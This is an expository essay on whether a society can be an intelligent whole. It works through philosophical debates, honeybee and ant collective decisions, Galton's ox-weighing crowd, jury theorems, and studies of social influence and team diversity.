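# Collective intelligence: is society an intelligent whole made of its members?

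## What it means to call a society intelligent

Collective intelligence is a group's success at cognitive tasks, where that success depends on how its members combine. The members may be bees, people or computer programs. A passenger aeroplane is an everyday product of collective intelligence. Nobody could build one alone from ore and crude oil, and nobody knows all the metallurgy, aerodynamics, electronics and traffic rules needed to get it from one city to the next. Yet societies build and fly thousands of them. Boucher, Hallin and colleagues (2023), in *Key defining concepts*, quote the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes technologies from the kayak to the aeroplane to ideas, practices and lucky errors that pass between connected minds over many generations, rather than to any single genius.

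People draw three conclusions of increasing strength from facts like this. The weakest is that, under some conditions, groups solve problems, remember or predict better than the individuals in them. This is a claim about performance, and it is compatible with any view about minds. Ten clerks who split a long calculation finish sooner than one clerk, but nobody infers that the ten have become a thinker. A stronger claim is that a group can itself be intelligent or have a mind, so that a firm or a hive has beliefs and aims and does some thinking that is not just the thinking of its members. The strongest is the subcomponent claim, which says that society is the intelligent thing and that people are to society roughly what neurons are to a brain.

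These claims are easy to confuse. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence credits human progress mainly to groups such as tribes, states and markets, and only secondarily to a few extraordinary individuals. That is still a claim about performance. INTLEKT's *artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), an essay on digital technology and human thought, goes further, arguing that a society or an ecosystem can be the intelligent entity, that an apparent individual is often an ecosystem of cells and neurons, and that intelligence is therefore "collective by nature".

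The aeroplane supports the performance claim but not the other two. It is not evidence that society wants aeroplanes, or that an engineer is to the aircraft industry what a neuron is to a brain. Unlike an engineer, a neuron has, as far as anyone knows, no opinion about the whole it belongs to, and it cannot leave to join another. A group mind could also perform badly. A committee might have settled views and aims of its own and still decide worse than its best member would have.

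### From the artificial man to the supermind

People have long compared a society to a single living thing. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, with the sovereign for its soul, magistrates for joints, counsellors for memory, and equity and laws for reason and will. In the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer turned the comparison into a biological theory. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim turned it into a psychological one in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, calling the collective consciousness "the highest form of psychic life". He argued that an animal, or a person alone, can find food and the way home by sensation and habit. But people who hunt or feast together have to agree on dates, on who occupies which ground, and on what means will achieve the common goal, so they need shared concepts of time, space and cause. On this view, individuals reason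 with concepts that only a society could have produced.

In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, produces others of its kind, and protects itself and them, and a colony does all of this as a unit. The queen, males and young females act as its germ cells, and the sterile workers as the rest of its body. The colony can even repair itself. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen will raise a new brood. If the queen is removed, a worker will often start laying eggs, though these cannot replace everything the queen produced. Unlike Hobbes's artificial man, the colony has no ruler, and Wheeler rejected the idea that a "spirit of the hive" governs it instead. He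 included human society in the same series of organisms, but his detailed evidence was about ants. It was also evidence that a colony is alive, which does not show that it is intelligent, since an oak tree is alive too.

Boucher and colleagues, following the writer Geoff Mulgan, trace the phrase "collective intelligence" to two nineteenth-century authors. Robert Graves, a doctor, used it to mean the growing stock of medical knowledge, and John Pumroy, a political philosopher, used it to mean popular sovereignty. The field still has both senses, one for knowledge that builds up in a society over time and one for the ability of a group working on a common task. In 1978 Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff, describing a computer conferencing system, added the benchmark that a group should be able to decide at least as well as any single member. In the 1990s the philosopher Pierre Lévy wrote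 *Collective Intelligence*, apparently the first book devoted to the idea, according to a note on it by the physicist Michael Nielsen. Lévy's premise was that "No one knows everything, everyone knows something", and that computer networks could let people find and combine what each of them knows. He hoped for the mutual enrichment of individuals, which he contrasted with "the cult of fetishized or hypostatized communities", meaning communities that people treat as beings in their own right, in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collective Intelligence Versus the Expert Paradigm* reproduces.

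A research field followed. Faculty at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence helped to organise its conference series, which began in 2012, and its journal, which began in 2022. The centre's founder, Thomas Malone, uses the word "supermind" for a group whose members, which can include computers, act together in ways that seem intelligent.

### The individualist reply

The opposing view is methodological individualism, the doctrine that social scientists must explain social events by individuals' actions and the beliefs and aims behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the doctrine its classic form in 1922. Weber accepted statements that a state makes plans or a company suffers losses, but he held that in sociology they had to be shorthand for what particular people do, because only people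 act for reasons that an observer can understand.

Weber's doctrine allows that society may shape people's minds completely. It does not assume that people are formed in isolation, as were the men Hobbes once asked readers to imagine, who spring from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown before they meet. So Durkheim's point about shared concepts, even if it is right, does not refute the individualist, because people could get all their concepts from society and still be the only ones who think with them.

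The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster turned the doctrine into a useful test. Some Marxists held that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. Elster asked why any one capitalist would do it. A firm that stops hiring early gives up profit on every worker it turns away, while the benefit of lower wages goes mostly to its rivals. So each firm has a reason to keep hiring, even if unemployment would benefit capitalists as a class. Elster complained that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". The same complaint applies to much talk about what markets want or what civilisation is trying to do, because the fact that an outcome would benefit the whole is not evidence that the whole is pursuing it.

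Defenders of group minds often appeal to emergence. A property of a whole is emergent, in the ordinary sense, if none of the parts has it. Reduction means explaining the whole by its parts and the relations between them. A property can be both emergent and reducible, though writers tend to present the two ideas as rivals. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a path through a wood. The first walker takes the easiest route and flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes the same route slightly easier for the next walker, and repeated walks eventually form a path. The path has a course that nobody planned, and it helps people who never met those who made it. No single walk has these properties, but the walkers' choices and the effect of each walk on the next fully explain them.

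Durkheim, in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (English edition 1982), drew the opposite lesson from a similar case. Bronze is hard although the copper, tin and lead in it are soft, so the hardness lies in the mixture rather than in any ingredient. Durkheim concluded that social facts likewise reside in society and not in its members. The observation about bronze is correct, but the conclusion goes too far if it means that facts about the members and their relations could never explain the whole. Metallurgists do explain the hardness of bronze from its ingredients. Tin atoms are larger than copper atoms and distort the crystal around them, so the layers of the metal slide over each other less easily. But nobody can explain the hardness from the ingredients taken separately. Elster seems to have been comfortable with both points. After calling methodological individualism "trivially true",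 Elster edited, with the political theorist Hélène Landemore, a 2012 volume that describes collective intelligence as emergent because it comes from the interaction between minds.

Individualists can also claim too much. *Methodological individualism* (2008), an essay on the philosophy of social science, distinguishes full reduction from a weaker thesis, supervenience. If social facts supervene on individual facts, two societies cannot differ unless there is some difference among their individuals, but it may still be impossible to translate every social law into a law about individuals. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue that an explanation should stay at the level of the whole when the system has both higher-level and lower-level properties, many different arrangements of individuals could produce the same higher-level property, and that property has the same effects whichever arrangement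 produces it. Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. If it is true, it holds across countless different sets of voters and ministers, and a list of who thought what in one country would not reveal the pattern. This is a good argument for taking groups seriously as causes, but it does not show that they think, since inflation would also meet these conditions.

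### What counts as intelligence

How hard the bolder claims are to establish depends a great deal on what "intelligent" means, and there is no shortage of candidates. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, collected more than 70 definitions, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes. From the features that recur in them, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives perceptions from its surroundings and sends actions back. The formal version is a weighted sum,

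$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ runs over possible environments, $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments thus count for more than complicated ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the range of environments and rejects this preference for simplicity, so even people who share the informal definition may rank the same agents differently.

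Legg and Hutter's definition can apply to a society because it treats intelligence as an effect, and nothing in the formula depends on whether $\pi$ is a brain, a computer or a parliament. But it requires an agent with a boundary between it and its environment, and it is far from obvious where that boundary runs for a market or a civilisation. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) finds the definition problematic and examines how an intelligent agent comes to be a distinct individual. The agent also needs a goal, and not just any goal will do. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Stored knowledge is not enough either, since a library would then count as intelligent. Speed also matters, because an agent with unlimited time could solve hard problems just by trying vast numbers of possible solutions.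 This is a difficulty for anyone who cites the aeroplane as proof of a brilliant society, because it took many generations of trial and error to develop.

Psychologists who test people define intelligence differently. A statement signed by 52 experts describes it as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and many researchers identify intelligence with a statistical factor behind this tendency. An IQ score shows where a person ranks relative to other people. To apply this approach to groups, a researcher has to give many comparable groups the same varied set of tasks. This is feasible for small teams but impossible for humanity as a whole, because there is nothing to rank it against.

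Malone and Bernstein's *Handbook of Collective Intelligence* gives one of the easiest definitions to meet. It counts a group as intelligent if its collective behaviour shows characteristics such as perception, learning, judgement or problem solving, and its examples are families, armies, countries and companies. Almost any functioning organisation meets this definition. It is a sensible way to mark out a field of study, but meeting it does not show that a society has a mind.

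None of these definitions mentions consciousness, and it is best left out, because an observer can measure whether a group solves problems but there is no agreed way to find out whether it feels anything. Legg and Hutter point out that definitions which appeal to consciousness only shift the difficulty to another word. Durkheim conflated intelligence with consciousness, whereas Lévy firmly believed in collective intelligence but insisted that it "does not and will not have autonomous consciousness". A related risk is expecting groups to resemble us too closely. The philosopher Georg Theiner, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Theories of Group Cognition*, objects to the common assumption that groups must have minds in the same sense as individual humans do. A hive could be intelligent in some respects and quite unlike a person in all others.

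### Four questions for any case

Four questions help determine which of the claims a case supports, whether it is a swarm, a market or a crowd of AI programs.

1. Does the whole outperform its members? The answer depends on the comparison. A group may beat its average member easily and still lose to its best one, which is the standard Hiltz and Turoff set. A yes establishes the performance claim and nothing beyond it.

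2. Does its ability carry across tasks? Malone and Woolley (2020), in *Collective Intelligence*, distinguish specialised from general collective intelligence. A group that does one thing superbly may be closer to a good instrument than to an intelligent agent, at least if breadth matters as much as Legg and Hutter think.

3. Does interaction do the work? Sometimes a statistician could collect answers from people who never meet, average them, and get the same result. The success is then real, but it comes from the rule for combining the answers and from the spread of errors among them. If members change what the others notice, believe or do, and the result depends on it, there is more reason to speak of a process that belongs to the group.

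4. Does the whole have aims of its own? Elster's capitalists show how easily an observer can read a purpose into a result. To earn a yes, a group needs goals that guide what it does, that persist when some members leave, and that are not simply the goals its members already had. Without them it is hard to see what would make the group a mind in its own right, or what larger intelligence its members could be components of.

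## Honeybees choosing a nest: a decision no single bee makes

A honeybee swarm's choice of nest is a good first case because biologists understand it almost bee by bee. In late spring or early summer a strong colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and up to 10,000 bees cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of such a cluster although they carried no nectar or pollen, and worked out that they were reporting nest sites. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described what later research had added in American Scientist in 2006. Much of their evidence comes from Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that a swarm there has to consider the experimenters' nest boxes.

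### From scouting to take-off

Scouts search separately and may report a dozen or more cavities. They prefer a hollow of more than 20 litres, several metres up, with a small entrance. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, in which she runs forward shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run shows the direction of the site, and its duration shows the distance. She performs more circuits for a better site. After her first visit, she may perform 100 or more for an excellent site but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. Individual scouts vary a lot, so the difference is reliable only when several bees report on each site.

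Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site themselves, and dance for it only if they also find it good enough. One scout's mistake can therefore waste other bees' time, but it does not easily spread.

Each time a scout returns from her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits. A bee that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while a bee that starts with 30 performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total advertising. A scout that starts with $C$ circuits performs about $C(C+15)/30$, so the total grows roughly with the square of the first dance. More dancing brings more recruits, who dance in turn, so a good site's lead keeps growing. Scouts soon stop visiting a site after they stop dancing for it, and about 80 per cent of those who finish do not dance again for any site. The scouts come to agree largely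 because supporters of poor sites stop dancing, and much less because they switch to another site.

Scouts also silence each other. A scout from one site may butt her head against a bee dancing for another and buzz for about a fifth of a second. One such stop signal usually has no immediate effect, but a dancer that receives many soon stops. Seeley (2011) and five colleagues gave two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and painted the visitors to each box a different colour. While the choice was still open, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once the swarms began preparing to fly, scouts silenced dancers for both boxes alike.

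Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, found that swarms began preparing to leave when about 10 to 15 or more scouts were present at one nest box, even if others were still dancing for its rival. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient. Since scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, 15 bees at a site imply about 150 supporters. Seeley's group then tested this quorum by placing five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts were spread too thinly to form a quorum at any of them. The four swarms in the test took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box.

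After the scouts reach a quorum, they run through the cluster making a high-pitched piping signal, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. This usually takes an hour or more, and by then any remaining disagreement among the scouts has normally ended. If it has not, the swarm takes off but cannot fly away together and has to settle again.

Swarms usually choose the best site, but not always. Given one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, they chose the large one in four trials out of five. In the fifth, the two scouts that discovered the large box never danced. Most bees in a swarm see no site at all, and most of those that do see only one, so the swarm compares sites through the competition for scouts, not through individual bees' judgments. On the third question, whether the result comes from interaction among the members, the answer for swarms is clearly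 yes, because every stage after the first discoveries depends on what other bees have done.

### Scouts and neurons

James Marshall and colleagues compared this process formally with decisions in primate brains, in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009). When a monkey judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, separate groups of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for each answer, and the group that first reaches a threshold determines the response. The parts of the two processes correspond as follows, with later findings on stop signals included.

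| Term in the model | Brain | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | Firing rate of the neurons for one option | Number of scouts committed to one site |
| Noisy input | Signals from sensory neurons | Scouts' own inspections |
| Leak | Activity that fades without input | Scouts that stop dancing and visiting |
| Cross-inhibition | Inhibitory connections between groups | Stop signals between camps |
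| Threshold | Critical firing rate | Quorum at the site |

In both systems, a higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. When Seeley, Visscher and Passino varied the quorum in a computer model, 15 to 20 bees gave the best balance of speed and accuracy, close to the 10 to 20 they observed in real swarms.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives the swarm's side of the comparison as an equation for any number of sites. With two sites, A and B, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and $u$ the uncommitted share. Then

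$$\frac{da}{dt} = f_A\,u - \ell_A\,a + r_A\,u\,a - s_B\,a\,b$$

The terms stand, in order, for independent discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop signals from the other camp, and the equation for $b$ mirrors this one. The model explains how stop signals help when two sites are equally good. Subtract one camp's equation from the other's, and the stop-signal terms cancel:

$$\frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = (r u - \ell)(a - b)$$

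A small lead grows only if $r u$ is greater than $\ell$, which requires enough uncommitted scouts. Without stop signals, an evenly split swarm has too few uncommitted scouts, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays split. Stop signals make scouts from both camps uncommitted again. Above a critical signalling rate, whichever camp is ahead by chance recruits more of these scouts and wins.

The evidence that swarms and brains share an architecture is better than the evidence that both choose optimally. The fastest way to choose between two hypotheses at a given error rate is the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total of how strongly each observation favours one hypothesis over the other and stops when the total reaches a preset bound. In the most ambitious part of their 2009 paper, Marshall and colleagues showed that an insect colony might achieve this optimum, as simple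 models of the brain can. But in their optimal model, scouts converted each other directly from one site to another. Seeley's team found that real scouts silence their rivals instead, and calculated that direct conversion, combined with even a little decay, would leave a swarm permanently split between equal sites.

In other respects, bees and neurons do not correspond at all. Neurons have relatively stable wiring, while bees move around and meet mostly anonymous partners. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a summary of Marshall's later project, points out that some neural models assume evidence for each option arrives at an equal, steady rate, but a colony has to find its options. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) adds that a neuron either fires or does not, whereas biologists usually credit insects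 with graded responses. The largest difference is that a scout has a brain of her own. She can navigate, assess a cavity and report on it, and no single neuron does anything comparable.

Two systems can also share an equation without both making decisions. If independent discovery is left out, the swarm equation has the same form as the standard ecological model of species competing for space, and weeds competing for a field don't deliberate. The swarm differs because its competition reliably tracks something useful, the quality of the site, which is a good reason to call the process decision-making, at least for this one task.

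### Ants tested alone and together

Nobody has tested a lone bee on the swarm's task of choosing a nest, so the bee experiments cannot show whether a swarm chooses better than its members. Researchers can make that comparison with *Temnothorax* ants, because a single ant will choose between nests even when an experimenter isolates it. The colonies are also small, and one of 50 to 200 ants can live inside a nutshell.

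Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 ant colonies a dark nest with a large entrance and a brighter one with a small entrance. Ants like darkness and small entrances, so each nest had one advantage, and the colonies split about evenly. The experimenters then added a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the two but was clearly worse. The colonies ignored it, as a consistent chooser should, though people and many other animals do not. *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) reports a decoy test on both isolated ants and whole colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on the decoy, but the colonies did not.

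The likely reason is that an ant in a colony typically knows only one nest and so cannot make the misleading comparison. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) showed that a colony can effectively compare nests even if each ant simply accepts any site above her own threshold. This gives the colony an advantage over its members that goes beyond cancelling random errors, because isolated ants all tend to err in the same way.

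Groups can still choose badly. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues argue in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011) that any group relying on recruits who recruit others will look irrational under some conditions, because the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. Sasaki and Pratt found that ant colonies picked the better of two nests more often than isolated ants did when the nests differed only slightly, but less often when the difference was large. Feedback combines many weak judgements, which helps when the choice is hard. When the choice is easy, an ant that visits both nests can tell which is better, while feedback can still lock a colony into the worse one after an unlucky start.

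*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), by Tabea Dreyer and colleagues, extended the comparison to people. Ants and people each had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow gaps, in versions of the same maze scaled to their size. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. Larger ant groups did better. The ants pulled together in one direction and kept to it after hitting a wall, which gave the group a short-term memory that no single ant had. People understood the puzzle and on average outperformed the ants. But when the experimenters barred them from speaking or gesturing, groups of people did worse than individuals, because they settled on the most obvious move, which was often wrong. The result suggests that the benefit of a larger group depends on whether its members can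 share what they know, and that people need richer communication to do this because they know more.

### Is all intelligence collective?

Some researchers draw a broader conclusion from the resemblance between swarms and brains. Benjamin Falandays and colleagues, in *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (2023), argue that the same principles of interaction explain clever behaviour in animal groups, brains and cultures. A person's intelligence comes from neurons, none of which is intelligent, so they ask what is left to call individual intelligence. Patrick McMillen and Michael Levin, in *Collective intelligence* (2024), apply the idea to cells that build and repair bodies. In experiments from Levin's laboratory, tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places still grew into largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual routes until the face was nearly right.

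The approach has been useful. Seeley's team looked for cross-inhibition in swarms because models of the brain already relied on it, and found it. Applied to society, though, the approach risks making the word "collective" uninformative. If every intelligent thing is a collective, calling a society one does not distinguish it from a person or a frog embryo. Nor does it follow that every collective is intelligent. Defenders can reply that intelligence comes in degrees, and that one should measure how wide a range of problems each collective can solve. That seems right, but the neurons in a head make up an intelligent whole because of how they are organised, and one still has to find out whether bees or citizens are organised in a way that does the same.

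### Why a colony is a better candidate than a society

The fourth question is whether the whole has aims of its own, and a bee colony has a stronger case than most groups. Biologists call such a colony a superorganism, continuing Wheeler's comparison. Feinerman and Korman, in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, stress that its members, unlike cells, can move and decide on their own. But most of them do not reproduce, so they have little to compete over. A worker passes on her genes mainly through the queen's offspring, who are the worker's relatives. Every scout loses if the swarm picks a bad cavity and starves in winter, so no scout gains by exaggerating a site's merits.

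Close kinship only partly explains why conflict between workers stays low. Workers with the same father share three quarters of their genes by descent, but a queen mates with many males. If $k$ males father equal shares of the workers, the average relatedness between workers is $1/4 + 1/(2k)$. For twelve males that is about 0.29, less than the 0.5 between human siblings. Conflict also stays low because workers remove most of each other's eggs, as Ratnieks and Visscher showed in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). These eggs are unfertilised and could develop into males, but a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to an average fellow worker's (about 0.15).

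For bees, this answers Elster's complaint about purposes without a purposive actor. Colonies that choose good nests survive and produce more colonies, so natural selection can shape the dances and the quorum for the good of the whole. The goal also persists as individual scouts retire and others replace them, although evolution built it into the workers and the colony did not form it for itself. A human society, even if someone calls it a superorganism, lacks this common route to reproduction. Its members are mostly unrelated and have children of their own, and a person who assesses options for the group might well have a private stake in one of them.

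## Crowd estimates and market prices

People who judge something for a group may have private stakes in the answer, but a prize for accuracy can keep those stakes from biasing their judgments. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guessers won prizes, so nobody gained by misstating their estimate. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the entry cards. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he put the 787 legible guesses in order and took the middle one, on the democratic ground that a majority of competitors would reject any other as too high or too low. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb, while the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb.

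Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small errors in both figures. The middle guess was 1,208 lb, and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197 lb. The guesses had a standard deviation of 62 lb, or about 5 per cent of the ox's weight.

The crowd easily beat its typical member. But one competitor also guessed exactly 1,197 lb, and Galton's table implies that about one in nine came closer than the middle guess did. The competitors may not have been ordinary people either. Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and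 others who worked with cattle and judged dressed weight for a living.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Part of the crowd's success is a mathematical certainty. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the guesses, $\bar{x}$ their mean and $\theta$ the true value. Each person's error is the distance from that person's guess to the mean, plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$$

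Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term contains the average of $x_i - \bar{x}$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

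Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their mean is 105, and the squared distances from it are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The crowd's squared error is the difference, 375 − 350 = 25. This matches the mean's error of 5, which in this example is smaller than any member's error.

The squared error of a crowd's mean can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members. This holds for any list of numbers, including random ones, so it is no evidence that a crowd is thinking. It is also a poor argument for seeking variety for its own sake. If the third person guesses 185 instead of 125, the spread rises from 350 to 1,950, but the average squared error of the individuals rises even more, to 2,575. The mean is now 125, which is less accurate than one member's guess of 110. Variety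 helps when people err in different directions, which adding wilder guesses doesn't guarantee.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a more ambitious result for votes in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number of members $n$, that chance is

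$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three members are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. That probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 members and about 0.98 with 101. When members do worse than chance, enlarging the group makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

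Independence is the assumption that usually fails. A secret ballot does not secure it, because jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses. Suppose the evidence is sound in four cases out of five, and each juror is then right 70 per cent of the time. In the fifth case the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, each juror is still right 60 per cent of the time, but large juries do much worse than Condorcet's theorem implies:

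| Group size | Chance that the majority is right, independent errors | Chance that the majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The shared evidence barely matters with 11 jurors but matters a great deal with 101. Adding more jurors cannot raise the jury's chance of being right above 0.80, because a larger jury is more likely to be misled when the evidence is misleading. Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case of the same problem because they share the same training.

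Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining errors are independent, so the theorem could be applied to each state of the evidence separately. But jurors would then have to be better than chance even when the evidence is misleading, which is implausible. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups, as in the table. On their view, education and deliberation matter more than Condorcet's version suggests. That seems right, since accuracy in the example can exceed 0.80 only if the jurors have better evidence. Both theorems cover one question at a time, and majorities on several linked questions can contradict each other.

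### When people see each other's guesses

Galton's competitors each wrote down one guess. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people can see others' answers and revise their own. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions, such as how many murders were officially registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for every answer close to the truth. For two questions they were told nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw all the individual answers.

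Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range, yet the students became more confident. A government that consulted such a group would hear a dozen similar, confident answers and might reasonably, but wrongly, take the agreement as evidence that they were accurate.

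The choice of average also mattered. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary mean of the first guesses was 2,644, because some students were wrong by orders of magnitude. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of the huge ones, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean to measure the group's error. A crowd does not choose how its guesses are combined, and whoever does can get a poor estimate from a fairly wise crowd by choosing a bad method.

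The Zurich study's title is more pessimistic than its results. By the identity above, if the spread shrinks while the crowd's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate, and a later reanalysis confirmed that this had happened. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) examined 2,236 trials from six earlier studies. Estimates moved closer together in 90 per cent of them, and individuals usually became more accurate, even in conditions that made the group's mean less accurate. Discussion can therefore help participants while making the average of their opinions less useful to an outsider.

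In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that the group's average can improve too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker 2018) describes their experiment, in which 1,360 participants, most of them in networks of 40, estimated things like the calories in a plate of food. After each of the first two rounds, those in networks saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In the 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, about what one would expect from the Zurich result, but the error of the mean also fell by 10 per cent and that of the median by 12 per cent. Control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no significant improvement in either.

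The likely reason is that people who started out more accurate changed their answers less, so their guesses had more influence on the group's final estimate, although nobody had identified them as experts. In another 13 networks, one person had far more connections than the rest, and the group moved towards that person's opinion, whether or not this took it closer to the truth.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that equal influence is not always best. When first guesses include a few enormous ones, as with the Swiss population density, those few dominate the mean. If a randomly chosen person has the most influence, that person is unlikely to have made an extreme guess and can keep the group's estimate closer to the truth. When the guesses were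 more evenly distributed around their centre, equal influence did better. So interaction sometimes improves crowd estimates, but its effect depends on who influences whom and on what kind of mistakes people initially make.

### Random teams and teams of the best

Guessing a number is an unusually simple task. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated teams that search for a solution. There are 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the point with the highest value. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by its first step, moves there if the value is higher, tries the next step, and stops when none of the three helps. In a team, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. A team of ten solvers chosen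 at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a team of the ten that did best alone. Hong and Page's explanation is that the best solvers tend to be alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true", and drew lessons from it for hiring. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes fails, that wherever one solver gets stuck another can make progress, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 rolls almost certainly includes all six, so by assumption it always finds the answer. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and the best 50 results are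 kept, the team is almost certainly 50 copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random team wins only because the best team consists of copies of one solver, and employers do not choose among copies of one person.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing. The simulation is harder to dismiss, since its ten best solvers are all different. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, pointing out that teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than a typical random team. Defenders of the model replied that the measure is at fault because it compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. The lists Thompson printed support the defenders on this point. The ten best solvers in that run together used only 10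 of the 20 step sizes, while a sample random team used 19. The two teams scored 120 and 131 on Hong and Page's measure, so it misses most of the difference.

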